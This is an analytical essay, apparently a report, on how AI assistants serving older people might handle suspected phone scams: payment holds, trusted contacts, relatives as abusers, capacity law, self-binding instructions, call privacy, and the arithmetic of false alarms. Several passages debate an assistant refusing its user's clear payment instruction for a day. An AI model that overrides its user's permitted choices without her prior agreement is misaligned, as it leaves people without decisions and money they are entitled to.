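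A scammer who runs into a hold will try to have it removed. He could tell the mother to turn it off, raise the limit or add his number to her list of contacts. Changes that loosen the rules should therefore wait the same 24 hours, while changes that tighten them can take effect at once. The assistant will sometimes refuse a clear instruction from its user for a day as a result, which is hard to accept for people who think she has a right to make unwise decisions.

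### Telling the family during the call

Holding the assistant's payments can't stop the user from handing over cash, but a relative who hears of the call in time may be able to help. In April 2026, the South Korean carrier SK Telecom added the Family Care feature to its call app, A.Dot. When the app detects suspected voice phishing, it immediately sends a text message or push notification to up to 10 guardians the user has registered, according to OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026).

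The alert does not stop a payment, so a guardian has to notice it and reach the user, whose line may be busy because the scammer is keeping her on it. A neighbour who can knock on the door may be more useful than a son in another city. The alert also depends on the app recognising the fraud, and if the app misses it, the guardians are not alerted. A hold based on amount and recipient still applies in that case, so the hold and the alert work better together.

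A bank can act on a warning more directly than a relative can. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus and KB Kookmin Bank Use AI Call App "ixi-O"* describes an agreement between the two companies that resembles KT's with the banks' federation. If the arrangement works as planned, a warning from the phone could lead the bank to freeze the account before the user reaches the counter.

The second person should also be someone who is not on the call. Brightwell's grandson heard the callers' story with her and believed it too.

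American brokerage firms already ask their customers to name such a person. FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make a reasonable effort to get the name of an adult trusted contact for each ordinary customer's account. The firm must tell the customer in writing that it may share account information with this person to deal with possible exploitation, or to check on the customer's health, contact details or legal representatives. A customer who names nobody can still open the account.

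Most investors have not named a trusted contact, apparently because nobody clearly asked them to. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42 percent had one. Of those who did not, 81 percent could not recall a firm asking them to name one, and 49 percent said they would be willing to. An assistant can ask the user to name one during setup, before there is an emergency.

### When the danger is a relative

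The main objection to consulting the family is that relatives steal from older people too. In the National Elder Mistreatment Study, Acierno, Hernandez and colleagues (2010) surveyed 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over by telephone, and 5.2 percent reported current financial abuse by a family member. Fraud by strangers is about as common. *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States* (2017), a meta-analysis by Burnes and colleagues, estimated that it affects 5.4 percent of older people each year.

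Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, found a lower rate in a survey of 4,156 people in New York State, with 2.7 percent reporting exploitation in the past year and 4.7 percent at any time since turning 60. Family members were responsible in 58 percent of cases, friends and neighbours in 17 percent, and home care aides in 15 percent. The true rates may be higher, because the survey left out people with cognitive impairment, who are among the easiest to exploit, and some victims may not have wanted to accuse a son or daughter over the phone. But these figures describe relatives in general, and most people would not knowingly choose a thief as their trusted contact.

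An abusive relative can misuse a payment hold. A son with a veto could stop his mother from hiring a lawyer or paying the deposit on a flat away from him. If he receives alerts, he learns what she is planning. If he set up the assistant, he may have named himself as her only contact and put his own account on the list of regular recipients, where no limit applies.

The existing rules deal with this danger unevenly. FINRA's definition of exploitation covers someone who misuses a power of attorney, which is legal authority to act for another person. The British power applies to fraud by anyone but the payer, so it can cover a relative. Singapore's power covers relatives only in part, because its Act defines a scammer as someone who has interacted with the victim by remote communication. That would normally exclude a nephew who lives with the victim and asks for money in person.

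Naming several contacts prevents any single relative from controlling the outcome. It helps most if the contacts come from different parts of the user's life, since two brothers who live together may also be working together. The assistant should follow FINRA's rule that a firm need not notify a trusted contact it suspects. It should also leave out anyone who would receive the payment, so if the son asks for $8,000, it should tell someone else. The drawback is privacy, because if a user names 10 contacts, 10 people hear about a call after a single false alarm.

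Notifying contacts without letting them block the payment removes much of an abuser's power. A FINRA trusted contact works this way and cannot make decisions about the account or trade in it. The drawback is that a mother who still believes the scammer can pay him when the wait is over. That seems acceptable for a family emergency, because one conversation with the real Nina should end the deception. The defence is weaker in a case like the one in Singapore, where the victim kept believing for months.

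Contacting a second person also reveals information about the user, so the assistant should say as little as it can. "Your mother has had an urgent request for money. Please ring her" is enough to start a conversation. The message leaves out the recipient and the amount because a controlling son would learn from them that she was trying to pay a lawyer.

A contact who gains nothing from the account has less reason to interfere. FINRA's *Trusted Contact Persons* refers to a separate rule that already applies this principle to brokers, generally requiring them to decline when a customer wants to make them a beneficiary or give them a power of attorney. By the same standard, a child who expects to inherit is a poor choice, since every gift the mother makes to someone else reduces the inheritance. But the New York figures show that friends and carers steal too, and an old colleague with no stake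 in the money may have no idea where Nina is. So the assistant can ask relatives where Nina is, without mentioning money, and tell the colleague about the payment.

The hold should also apply to every contact. A relative who uses the mother's login or a power of attorney to send himself $8,000 should face the same wait as a stranger, and the mother should hear about it directly. Payments to family members therefore need a weekly limit too, even if she pays them often.

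A log that the mother can read would show each request, each hold, whom the assistant told and who changed the settings. It could reveal that her son had raised his own limit in March. The log is useful only if he cannot edit it and she reads it, which is unlikely if she has dementia or if he manages her phone. Brokerage firms must keep records of every hold and show them to FINRA on request, so someone outside the firm can check them. The mother could arrange a similar check by having the assistant send a copy of the log each month to a contact outside the family. If she cannot see the screen, the assistant could also read the entries aloud to her.

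## The case for warning the user and leaving the decision to them

A payment hold lets the assistant refuse its own user, if only for a day. Some people think it should never have that power. In their view, the assistant should tell Nina's mother that the caller couldn't give the code word and that nobody in the family has answered, then ask what she wants to do. If she still wants to send $8,000, the assistant should send the money.

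The argument has four premises:

1. Adults may spend their own money as they choose, even badly.
2. Growing old does not end that right.
3. The assistant works for its user, not for the people who expect to inherit from her.
4. A block she cannot override takes the right away, however kind the motive.

### The right to choose badly

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, forbids treating someone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The Act's official *Code of Practice* gives the example of Mr Garvey, a 40-year-old with a history of mental health problems. He wants to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and tour Scotland for six months. His psychiatric nurse fears that he will miss treatment. He has discussed this with the nurse, understands the risk and still wants to go, so the choice is his.

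Under the Act, anyone who doubts that a person can make a particular decision must show that incapacity is more likely than not. The New Law Journal reports a 2025 ruling that courts must presume capacity unless the evidence clearly rebuts it, even when the person refuses an assessment. So a user's telling her assistant not to interfere isn't evidence that she can't decide.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects disabled people's equal right to control their own financial affairs. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the convention, goes further than English law in its *General comment No. 1 (2014)*. It distinguishes mental capacity, the skill of making decisions, from legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and act on them. In its view, a lack of mental capacity never justifies removing legal capacity.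 It objects to tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information, partly because assessors apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and partly because nobody can reliably assess how another person's mind is working. The second objection applies especially to an assistant that has only a voice on a phone line to judge from.

Care workers have a related idea called dignity of risk. In *Dignity of Risk Attuned Care*, Murray and Durette (2025) write that taking risks can improve people's lives, and that older adults with frailty or dementia can, with support, take reasonable risks that fit their values. They list ageism, overprotective attitudes and misconceptions about liability among the obstacles. Health professionals quoted in *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* add that hospitals act to prevent falls because they can measure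 them, but rarely consider the harm of denying someone a choice. An assistant's developer could easily make the same mistake, since it can measure fraud losses but not the gifts a grandmother stopped giving because she was tired of explaining them.

There is less evidence about how older people themselves would balance freedom against safety. In *Dignity of Risk Education With Healthcare Staff*, Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 staff after workshops on dignity of risk. One of the staff's main takeaways was that older adults often value autonomy over safety. But this was the impression of staff who had just been taught to respect autonomy, and only about 30 percent of participants responded.

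### Age and family interests

The premise about age is the easiest to defend. Under the Act, no one can be found to lack capacity simply because of their age, and the Isle of Man Government's *Frequently asked questions* on its Capacity Act 2023 lists this among the law's seven basic principles. An assistant that tightened its limits when a user turned 70 would be making the kind of assumption these laws rule out.

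Deciding whom the assistant serves is harder, because relatives often pay for it, set it up and feel responsible for the person who uses it. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of imagined AI agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each consisting of a person with memory problems and a family carer. The healthy participants wanted to control the agent themselves, but carers also wanted control because they felt ultimately responsible. One 80-year-old woman liked the idea of an agent that simply reported facts, "as opposed to a son who might be trying to take away your freedom".

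The Code gives the example of Mrs Collins, who is 82 and has had a stroke. She likes her son's suggestion that she sell her house and move in with him, but her daughter asks the hospital consultant for information that would help stop the sale. The consultant replies that the stroke has not affected Mrs Collins's mind, so the decision is hers. An assistant should give much the same answer to a daughter worried about a payment.

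Relatives can have a stake in the money beyond any inheritance, though. A husband may depend on the same savings for his care, as in the Singapore case, where the family worried about paying for the father's heart surgery. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adult child who helped repay more than 100,000 yuan of gambling debts that their mother had run up after losing money in an investment scheme. This gives relatives a reason to ask for limits on shared money, but the assistant still works for the user.

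### Whether a deceived user has really chosen

The argument is weaker when the user has been deceived. Mr Garvey knew the facts and weighed them differently from his nurse. Nina's mother wants to get her daughter out of jail, and paying a thief won't do that. If the assistant knew the story was false, it would be carrying out her wishes by stopping the payment. John Stuart Mill made this point in *On Liberty* (1859) with the example of a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

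Mill added that when the danger is uncertain, others should normally only warn the man and let him decide. The assistant is usually uncertain too. After six minutes of checks, it put the chance of fraud at 57 percent, which left a 43 percent chance that Nina really was in a cell. Refusing to pay would serve her mother's wishes only if the caller was lying.

The legal texts contain the same tension. The Code distinguishes unwise decisions, which people have a right to make, from decisions made without understanding the risks. The UN Committee includes deception among the signs of undue influence and calls for safeguards against such influence, although it means influence by the people who help someone decide, not by a stranger on the phone. It also insists that the safeguards respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

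A good warning can bring the mother much closer to Mr Garvey's position. The Code recommends describing the likely consequences of acting and of not acting, in no more detail than the person can use, and without overbearing pressure. The assistant might tell her, "If this is a scam, you probably won't get the $8,000 back. If it's true and you wait, Nina may spend the night at the station, and you can pay the court in the morning." If she understands that and still wants to pay, she does so knowing the likely consequences. Whether frightened users take in such warnings is an empirical question.

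### An hour of panic

Someone can know the facts but be too frightened to use them in making a decision. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. The disturbance can be temporary, and the Code mentions distress after a death or shock as a possible cause.

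English judges had already accepted that fear could disable a person's judgement. The BMJ's *Appeal court rules against compulsory caesarean sections* reports the case of MB, a pregnant woman with a phobia of needles. The Court of Appeal found that the phobia had temporarily disabled her judgement, and it allowed doctors to operate. But the judges also held that a competent woman may refuse treatment "for religious reasons, other reasons, or for no reasons at all", even if refusing endangers her life.

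Panic can therefore leave someone temporarily unable to make one decision but still able to make others. But most frightened people can still think, and outsiders are bad at telling who can't. In another of the Code's examples, Mr Jackson arrives at hospital after a road accident, in shock and unable to speak. Staff conclude from his noises and gestures that he lacks capacity, until a nurse realises that some of the gestures are sign language. He calms down as soon as she signs to him. An assistant could easily mistake a sobbing user's distress for a lack of capacity in the same way.

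When incapacity is temporary, the Code suggests postponing the decision if possible. A payment hold does this without judging anyone's state of mind, since it depends only on the amount and the recipient. That is a good reply to the charge that holds treat older people as incompetent. It doesn't fully answer the UN Committee, which wants autonomy respected "including in crisis situations", because a delay that someone else imposes on the mother still overrides her.

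### When capacity varies

People with dementia can lose the ability to make some decisions while keeping the ability to make others. Mrs Arnold, in the Code, can shop and check her change but no longer understands her investments, even after her son explains the options. He can use his power of attorney for the investments while she continues to handle everyday money. In another example, Walter sometimes forgets his great-grandchildren's names, but he recognises them and wants to buy each of them premium bonds, a British government savings product. His solicitor assesses him and finds that he can make that decision.

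Capacity can also vary with the time of day. *Common obstacles challenges and barriers*, from the English health service provider Mersey Care, notes that a person with dementia may decide better in the morning and lose that ability as the day goes on. If a user is known to follow this pattern, the assistant could raise important questions in the morning. If a caller demands money at nine in the evening, the time is another reason to wait.

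A change in habits can be a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity. In one of the Code's examples, Cyril, who has early dementia, spends nearly £300 on fish from a door-to-door salesman. He has always liked fish, and the Code does not treat this purchase alone as proof that he can't manage his money. His daughter then discovers that he has overpaid his cleaner several times and can't account for payments from his savings. She uses the power of attorney he gave her to take control of his chequebook, and can still leave him enough for everyday needs.

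An assistant might notice Cyril's payments sooner than his daughter did. It should show them to him and, if he has agreed to this in advance, to someone who can arrange a proper assessment. It should not make the assessment itself, because it would be judging him mainly from his transactions, which don't show whether he understood an explanation. If it judged wrongly, he could lose control of all his money.

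### Binding oneself in advance

Nina's mother can still pay without the assistant if it refuses, so the claim that a block takes away the user's right to decide is only partly true of assistants. But a blind or housebound user may depend on the assistant for every payment, so a refusal could stop her from paying at all.

It also matters who set the limit. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes relational autonomy, a feminist account in which people can exercise autonomy by delegating tasks to others who carry out their decisions. The mother delegates in this way through her standing instruction to wait 24 hours before any payment over $500 to a new recipient, so an assistant that makes her wait is following her own rule. She might word the instruction this way: "Make me wait, whatever I say at the time. After that, do as I ask."

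Philosophers call this precommitment, or a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him even if he begs. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, people have promoted similar agreements for severe episodic mental illness since the 1970s. While well, a patient instructs doctors to treat her during a later episode even if she refuses, and some countries' laws now provide for this.

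Contracts that bind a person in advance are usually justified because the person expects a period of poor judgement. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects them for people who receive animal organs, because those patients don't expect to become temporarily irrational. The justification fits a scam call better, since the user can foresee that a convincing caller will frighten her. It is still weaker than it is for mania, because fear is not an illness and she will probably remain legally competent throughout. Her contract would also restrict her much less, since it delays a payment by a day, while a psychiatric contract may lead to detention and forced treatment.

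A major difficulty with the psychiatric contracts is being certain that the patient's capacity is impaired when doctors enforce them. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that supporters usually want them enforced even when the patient is most likely competent. The mother can avoid that dispute by tying her rule to an amount and a recipient. This matches the UN Committee's position that people should decide for themselves when an advance directive starts and ends, and that this shouldn't depend on a finding that they lack mental capacity. But the Committee is discussing people who may be unable to communicate their wishes, while the mother is clearly telling the assistant to send the money.

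The mother may also know something she did not know when she made the rule. *Consent in flux* considers people who agree to have a brain implant removed after trying it, then change their minds because of the experience. It argues that if they are still competent, the old agreement should not automatically prevail. In an emergency call, however, most of what the mother has just learned comes from the person asking for money. If the assistant can confirm it independently, the wait can end early. Sometimes she will be right but unable to show it, and the rule will delay her by a day.

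Her consent may not have been free. NICE, which issues guidance for health and care services in England, warns that the person someone chooses to support them in a decision may be exerting undue influence or coercion. Mondaq's *Undue influence and restrictions imposed on existing lasting powers of attorney* describes a case in which a judge found undue influence by a daughter and restricted an existing power of attorney. A son could persuade his mother to accept a limit of $20 and call it her own choice. The assistant should therefore explain the rule to her when he isn't there, show her what it would have delayed over the past year, and ask her each year whether she wants to keep it.

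She must also be able to cancel the limit. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which concerns refusing food and drink in late-stage dementia, argues that people can revoke a directive only if they understand what they are revoking. A mother who says "turn off the limit" during a scam call usually does understand, so her cancellation is valid, though it takes effect only after the 24-hour delay. The limit should then end without anyone else's permission, because she should not be permanently bound by a rule, even one she set herself.

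Healthy people are best placed to write such an instruction, but they may be the least interested in doing so. Many of the healthy participants in Chang and colleagues' study resisted having an agent that would support them in decline, and some feared that adopting one would make decline more likely. Participants who already had memory problems were more willing. One 70-year-old woman compared the agent's instructions to a will, which you have to settle "while you have your mental faculties". An assistant could offer the 24-hour rule to users of every age as an ordinary fraud-protection setting, so that choosing it would not feel like preparing for dementia.

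### "I know it may be a scam, send it anyway"

If the mother has heard the warning and sincerely gives this answer, the argument from deception is much weaker. Her choice may also be sensible. At a 57 percent chance of fraud, sending $8,000 means an expected loss of $4,560 to a thief, against a 43 percent chance of getting Nina out tonight. The gamble is worth it to her if she values Nina's release tonight at more than about $10,600, beyond the bail itself. The assistant can estimate the odds, but only she can judge that value. A rich mother might put it far higher, while one living on a small pension might not be able to take the risk.

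*GrandGuard* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its safety policy for chatbots that talk to older people treats instructions for wire transfers, gift cards or cryptocurrency payments as unsafe when they could expose the user to fraud, particularly if someone else prompted the request or it comes with an urgent story. The chatbot may either explain the scam, or refuse and give safety advice. This is a reasonable default for a chatbot that knows only what the user types. But if a personal assistant followed the same policy, even a well-informed adult could not get it to make her payment.

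The user's word alone is not enough, because a caller could have told her what to say. The assistant should ask her to end the call, then to explain in her own words what might be false about the request and what she would lose. If she has a standing instruction to wait before paying, the assistant should wait as she asked and then pay. If she has none, it can urge her to wait, but it should not impose a delay she never agreed to. The company that makes the assistant could set a short default delay for all users, provided it tells them during setup and lets them change it.

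People caught in a scam deny it more often than not. Wang and colleagues found 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded an older person's reaction, and in 68 percent of them the person resisted warnings or stayed involved. The share was 91 percent for romance scams and 32 percent for scammers posing as officials. Relatives probably post more often when persuasion has failed, so the true rates may be lower. The gap between types of fraud is still useful to know, because a day's wait can end a panic but will do little for someone who has believed in an online lover for a year.

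One woman in these posts did accept that her correspondent might be lying. She said he still talked kindly to her, and asked her family to let her find out for herself. Dignity of risk would be a good reason to leave her alone if she were sending him $30 a month, but if she were sending him her rent money, the assistant should at least tell her each time how much she had sent and how much she had left. Under the Code, repeated choices that put someone at significant risk of exploitation are a reason to investigate further, but not proof of incapacity.

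### A grandson the family distrusts

Suppose a grandmother wants to send her grandson Daniel $2,000 for rent. His parents think he will spend it on drugs and have asked her not to give him any more money. The assistant calls Daniel's saved number, and he confirms the request. This rules out an impostor, but his parents object to her giving money to Daniel himself.

The assistant should make the payment, subject to any limit the grandmother has set for relatives. She may know about the drugs and think that a young man with a home has a better chance of stopping. The Code explicitly protects decisions that make family members unhappy. The assistant also shouldn't tell his parents about the gift unless she has asked it to share such information. In one of the storyboards that Chang's team used, an agent notices that a woman has been giving her niece unusually large sums and tells the woman herself,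 which informs her without putting her relatives in charge.

Daniel could still be exploiting her. The Court of Protection, which rules on matters concerning people who may lack mental capacity, had to distinguish generosity from abuse in a 2026 case, *Richard John Shearing v PG & Anor*. The judge did not find that every withdrawal from PG's account was abusive, and he accepted that some payments may have begun with friends taking turns to pay. But the couple who benefited knew that PG had cognitive difficulties and repeatedly gave false accounts of why they had received his money.

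The assistant should therefore pay attention to how Daniel gets the money as well as how much he gets. If he gives a different reason each time, answers questions on the grandmother's behalf or wants her to stop seeing her friends, the assistant should speak to her when he isn't there. Wang and colleagues found attempts to isolate the victim in 21 percent of posts about exploitation by carers or relatives, more than in any other type of case. If the grandmother says she is afraid of what Daniel will do if she refuses, the payment is not a gift, and the assistant should offer to delay it and connect her with someone outside the family who can help.

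### Who else the assistant hears

Control over one's own life includes being able to talk to people privately. An assistant that listens to every call to catch scammers also hears a grandmother discuss her test results, her will and her opinion of her son. If she knows the assistant could alert him, she may stop mentioning these things on the phone.

The people who call her have even less say. Daniel might tell his grandmother about his addiction because he trusts her to keep it secret, but he never agreed to have her software monitor their calls. Carers in Chang and colleagues' study did not want to have to watch what they said near an agent, and one feared that it might report an incriminating remark to the police. A woman with memory problems worried that the agent would "rat you out" if her children asked it about her driving.

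Recording laws may give callers some protection. Florida and California, where Brightwell and Del Mastro live, generally require everyone on a private call to consent before anyone records it. It is less clear how such laws apply to software that analyses a call on the user's phone and stores nothing. Even where such analysis is legal, the assistant should tell callers that it is listening. An honest caller can then wait to discuss private matters in person, and a scammer may hang up.

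Google and LG Uplus analyse calls on the phone itself, but a relative could still read an alert or a saved transcript. The assistant should therefore delete what it hears when the call ends, keeping only a short record of any request for money and the checks it made. Relatives should not be able to turn on monitoring without the user's agreement, although some want to. In Wang and colleagues' data, families monitored the older person's phone or internet use in 17 percent of the posts where she resisted their warnings and 7 percent of those where she accepted them.

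A payment hold works without the assistant listening to calls, so the grandmother can have separate settings for listening and payments. She should be able to turn off listening immediately, either permanently or for a single call, such as one with her doctor. Any change that loosens her payment limits should still take 24 hours, so that a scammer who persuades her to turn off listening has to wait for the money.

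## What false alarms cost and when a check is worth making

If Nina really is at the police station, an assistant that turns away her call or blocks her bail payment leaves her there. Any way of handling suspicious requests will sometimes block an honest caller. How strict an assistant should be depends on how often that happens and how much harm it does. There is less evidence on either than on the cost of fraud, because banks and police forces publish totals of the losses people report to them, but nobody counts the honest callers whose relatives hung up on them.

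### Missed calls and family quarrels

The best evidence concerns medical calls, which often come from unfamiliar or withheld numbers. Some older people in the focus groups for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* had missed urgent medical messages because they ignored all unknown callers. A grandson had advised one participant to do this because "if it's that important, they'll leave a message".

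Younger people miss these calls too. EMARKETER's *Spam concerns are making it harder for providers to reach patients* reports a survey in which 66 percent of US adults said they had ignored an important call because they took it for spam. Doctors and other medical providers made 45 percent of those missed calls. The survey comes from Cloaked, a company that sells privacy tools, and it can only cover calls that people later found out were genuine.

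Some hospitals make the problem worse by hiding their numbers. In *Exploring the acceptability and experience of receiving diabetes and pregnancy care*, clinicians said their calls showed up as from a private caller, and that some pregnant patients didn't answer because they associated such calls with spam.

Missing an appointment reminder does little harm, but some calls can't wait. At 8:45 one evening in July 2024, Donald Caillier's phone showed "Unknown Caller". Caillier says he first suspected a scam, but the call was from a transplant centre in Mississippi that had a kidney for him. He had been waiting for one since 2019. He reached the hospital by 11:05 and had the operation the next morning. He could have lost the kidney if an assistant had sent unknown callers to voicemail.

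People who fear missing such a call may turn their protection off. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, tells patients in *How to Prevent Missed Calls on Your Smartphone* to switch off the iPhone setting that silences unknown callers and to change the equivalent setting on Android. This makes sense for someone expecting an oncologist's call, but it also lets fraudsters through, and seriously ill people are among those an assistant most needs to protect. Scam alerts are as easy to turn off. Samsung enables its alert by default on newer Galaxy phones, but users can disable it in the settings (Kim, *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*), and Samsung has not said how many do.

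The harm to families is harder to measure. RNZ (2026) describes a New Zealand woman who wanted to move her savings from a term deposit to her own account. The bank froze the savings because her son objected, and she later transferred his power of attorney to two of her daughters. The case was a dispute about a joint account rather than a suspected scam, and she had already told the bank to confirm her son's instructions with her, so the hold may not have caused the rift. But it shows how a hold can draw a bank into a family quarrel. A daughter whose mother's assistant refused to believe her might also be slow to ask for help again, but no one has studied this.

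Telling honest callers that they have been turned away is an easy way to reduce all these harms. A 2025 order from the FCC, which regulates American phone networks, requires carriers whose software blocks a call on an internet-based network to notify the caller with a standard code, so that mistakes are easier to correct. An assistant could also notify callers it turns away, offer to take a message, and pass it on to the user immediately.

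### Genuine payments that banks stop

Banks interrupt genuine payments every day but publish little about it. The most useful figures come from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, which gave the Treasury data on payments made in 2021 through Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. About 1 payment in 10,188 went to a scammer, while banks' fraud systems flagged between 0.04 and 0.2 percent of payments. That is between 4 and 20 alerts for every successful scam.

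We can't tell from that ratio how many alerts were correct, because UK Finance doesn't count the scams that banks prevented. If banks prevented as many scams as they missed, between 5 and 25 percent of alerts were correct. The routine warnings that customers see when they pay someone new were far less accurate. About 10 percent of payments go to new recipients, and all of these trigger a warning, so at most 1 warning in 1,000 came before one of the reported scams.

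Banks often don't find out whether an alert was correct. One bank in the UK Finance data cancels a held payment if it can't resolve the alert by the end of the next business day, which happened with 38 percent of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payments behind 8 percent of all alerts, and the bank never learned what happened to the other 30 percent. Some of those customers had probably escaped a scam, and others may have paid the scammer through another bank. The rest would have had a genuine payment to make and either given up or found another way to make it.

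Complaints better show what those people go through. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and their banks, ruled on the case of Mr and Mrs W in 2026. Halifax had stopped their card payments to an investment company that Mr W said he had used for over 30 years. He went to a branch with his wife, who was ill, to get the block removed, and the bank then rejected several large cheques that he had told it to expect. The ombudsman found the checks reasonable but required Halifax to pay £500 for the distress its poor service had caused.

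In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, Mr S, who had been scammed before, spent about two hours on the phone trying to unblock his account to make an urgent payment. He said that a branch manager humiliated him in public and made him leave by a back door. His compensation was £240. In a third case, a man said he had spent six hours trying to make an investment, which went through a day late. His bank paid him £125.

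Delays can also cost customers money. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that a New Zealand bank refused to transfer $500,000 for a gold purchase, and the customer later had to pay more because the exchange rate had moved. The country's banking ombudsman rejected his complaint about the delay, though the customer accepted $1,500 from the bank for how it had explained the reason for the delay.

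These awards are a rough guide at best. Most of the money was for rude or incompetent service rather than the check itself, and people with minor grievances seldom go to an ombudsman. Across the whole market, the harm may be small. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which assessed Britain's refund rules for the payments regulator, found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments harder, mainly those banks considered risky. It found little evidence of wider harm to consumers, and use of Faster Payments kept growing. But total payments could keep growing even if the checks caused a few thousand people several hours of serious distress.

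### Why most alarms would be false

The number of false alarms for each scam caught depends heavily on the base rate, the share of calls that are fraudulent. Kim reports that the South Korean carrier KT credits its detection service with preventing 3,000 phone scams among more than 46.8 million calls in 2025. If those were all the scams, about 1 call in 15,600 was fraudulent. At that rate, a detector that catches 97 percent of scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary calls would raise about 160 false alarms for each scam it caught.

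| | Scam calls | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2,910 | 467,970 |
| No alarm | 90 | 46,329,030 |
| Total | 3,000 | 46,797,000 |

The detector would raise about 160 false alarms for each true one. A woman who takes five calls a day would get a false alarm roughly every three weeks and a real scam call about once in eight and a half years. She would hear about 150 false alarms, on calls from people such as her dentist, her bank and her children, before the scam call came.

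Catching more scams would hardly help, because a perfect catch rate would add only 90 true alarms. The false-alarm rate is what matters. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of scams the detector catches and $a$ the share of ordinary calls it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{rb}{rb + a(1-b)}$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate $a$ must equal $rb/(1-b)$. With KT's figures, that is 0.0062 percent, or about one false alarm per 16,000 ordinary calls.

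Published tests don't come close to this. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) reports tests of a detector that reads text conversations. It wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations (2.7 percent), more than 400 times too many. The researchers then wrote 76 harmless conversations that opened the way scams do, and the detector flagged 5 of them (6.6 percent). Nine of the 76 were genuine requests for help from relatives, and the detector flagged one of those nine. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate for such requests could be anywhere from about 2 to 44 percent.

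KT's 3,000 is too low a count of scams because it leaves out those the service missed. It also looks low beside KT's earlier figures. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* reports that, after the first version of the service launched in January 2025, KT was able to verify 1,528 of the calls it had flagged and found that 90.3 percent were scams. That makes about 1,380 scams in the first quarter alone, nearly half of the total for the year. If the true number of scams was ten times KT's count, the detector in the table would raise 16 false alarms for each true one. Even if it was a hundred times KT's count, false alarms would outnumber true ones.

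The Asia Business Daily reports that KT has acknowledged false alarms on calls about bills and payment collection. The company has not said how many there were, so nobody outside KT can replace the assumed 1 percent with a real figure.

### When the caller wants money in secret

An assistant can avoid most false alarms by ignoring calls that contain no request. Few genuine callers ask for a large sum the same day and beg the listener not to tell anyone, so a caller who does both is much more likely to be committing fraud.

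The size of the increase depends on how often genuine callers make the same request. Suppose half of all scam calls include an urgent, secret request for money, and 1 genuine call in 10,000 does. The request is then 5,000 times as likely in a scam, and the chance of fraud rises from 1 in 15,600 to 24 percent. If only 1 genuine call in 100,000 includes such a request, the chance rises to 76 percent. Someone who takes 2,000 calls a year would get a genuine request of this kind about once every five years at the first rate and once every fifty at the second. Either rate seems possible, and families surely differ.

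A scam-script detector adds little at this point. It reacts to the same words that already made the assistant suspicious, so counting its alarm as separate evidence would make the assistant far too confident.

### Paying, refusing or checking

To decide what to do at a given level of suspicion, the assistant needs to compare the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that the request is fraudulent, $L$ the loss from paying a fraudster and $D$ the harm of refusing a genuine request. Paying has an expected cost of $pL$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Refusing is better when:

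$$p > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

If $L$ is $15,000, the amount Sharon Brightwell lost, and $D$ is $500, which is of the same order as the ombudsmen's awards, then refusing is better than paying whenever the chance of fraud is above 3.2 percent. At that threshold, about 29 of every 30 people the assistant refused would be telling the truth, even though the calculation seems to justify refusing them.

The assistant can also check the request, then pay if the caller passes and refuse if the caller fails. Let $c$ be the cost of the check, $m$ the chance that a fraudster passes it and $f$ the chance that a genuine relative fails it. The expected cost of checking is:

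$$c + pmL + (1-p)fD$$

The first term is the time and effort of checking, the second is money lost to fraudsters who pass the check, and the third is harm to relatives who fail it. Suppose the check costs $5, a fraudster passes 2 percent of the time, and a genuine relative fails 10 percent of the time.

| Chance of fraud | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of checking | Expected cost of refusing |
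|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15 | $55 | $500 |
| 1% | $150 | $58 | $495 |
| 10% | $1,500 | $80 | $450 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $180 | $250 |
| 90% | $13,500 | $280 | $50 |

Checking is best when the chance of fraud is between about 0.4 and 59 percent. Below that range, the assistant should pay without checking, because a check would mostly inconvenience honest people. Above it, so few callers are genuine that the losses to the occasional fraudster who passes outweigh the benefit of paying the genuine ones. A better check raises the upper limit, to 96 percent if only 1 fraudster in 1,000 could pass.

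Under this rule, an alarm that is almost always wrong can still be useful if the assistant responds by checking. An alarm from the detector in the KT example means a 0.6 percent chance of fraud, which is far too low to justify refusing anyone but just high enough to justify a check if the caller wants $15,000. The assistant would make about 162 checks for each real scam. Those checks would cost $810 in time and trouble and around $8,000 in harm to genuine callers who failed them, but would prevent nearly $15,000 in losses.

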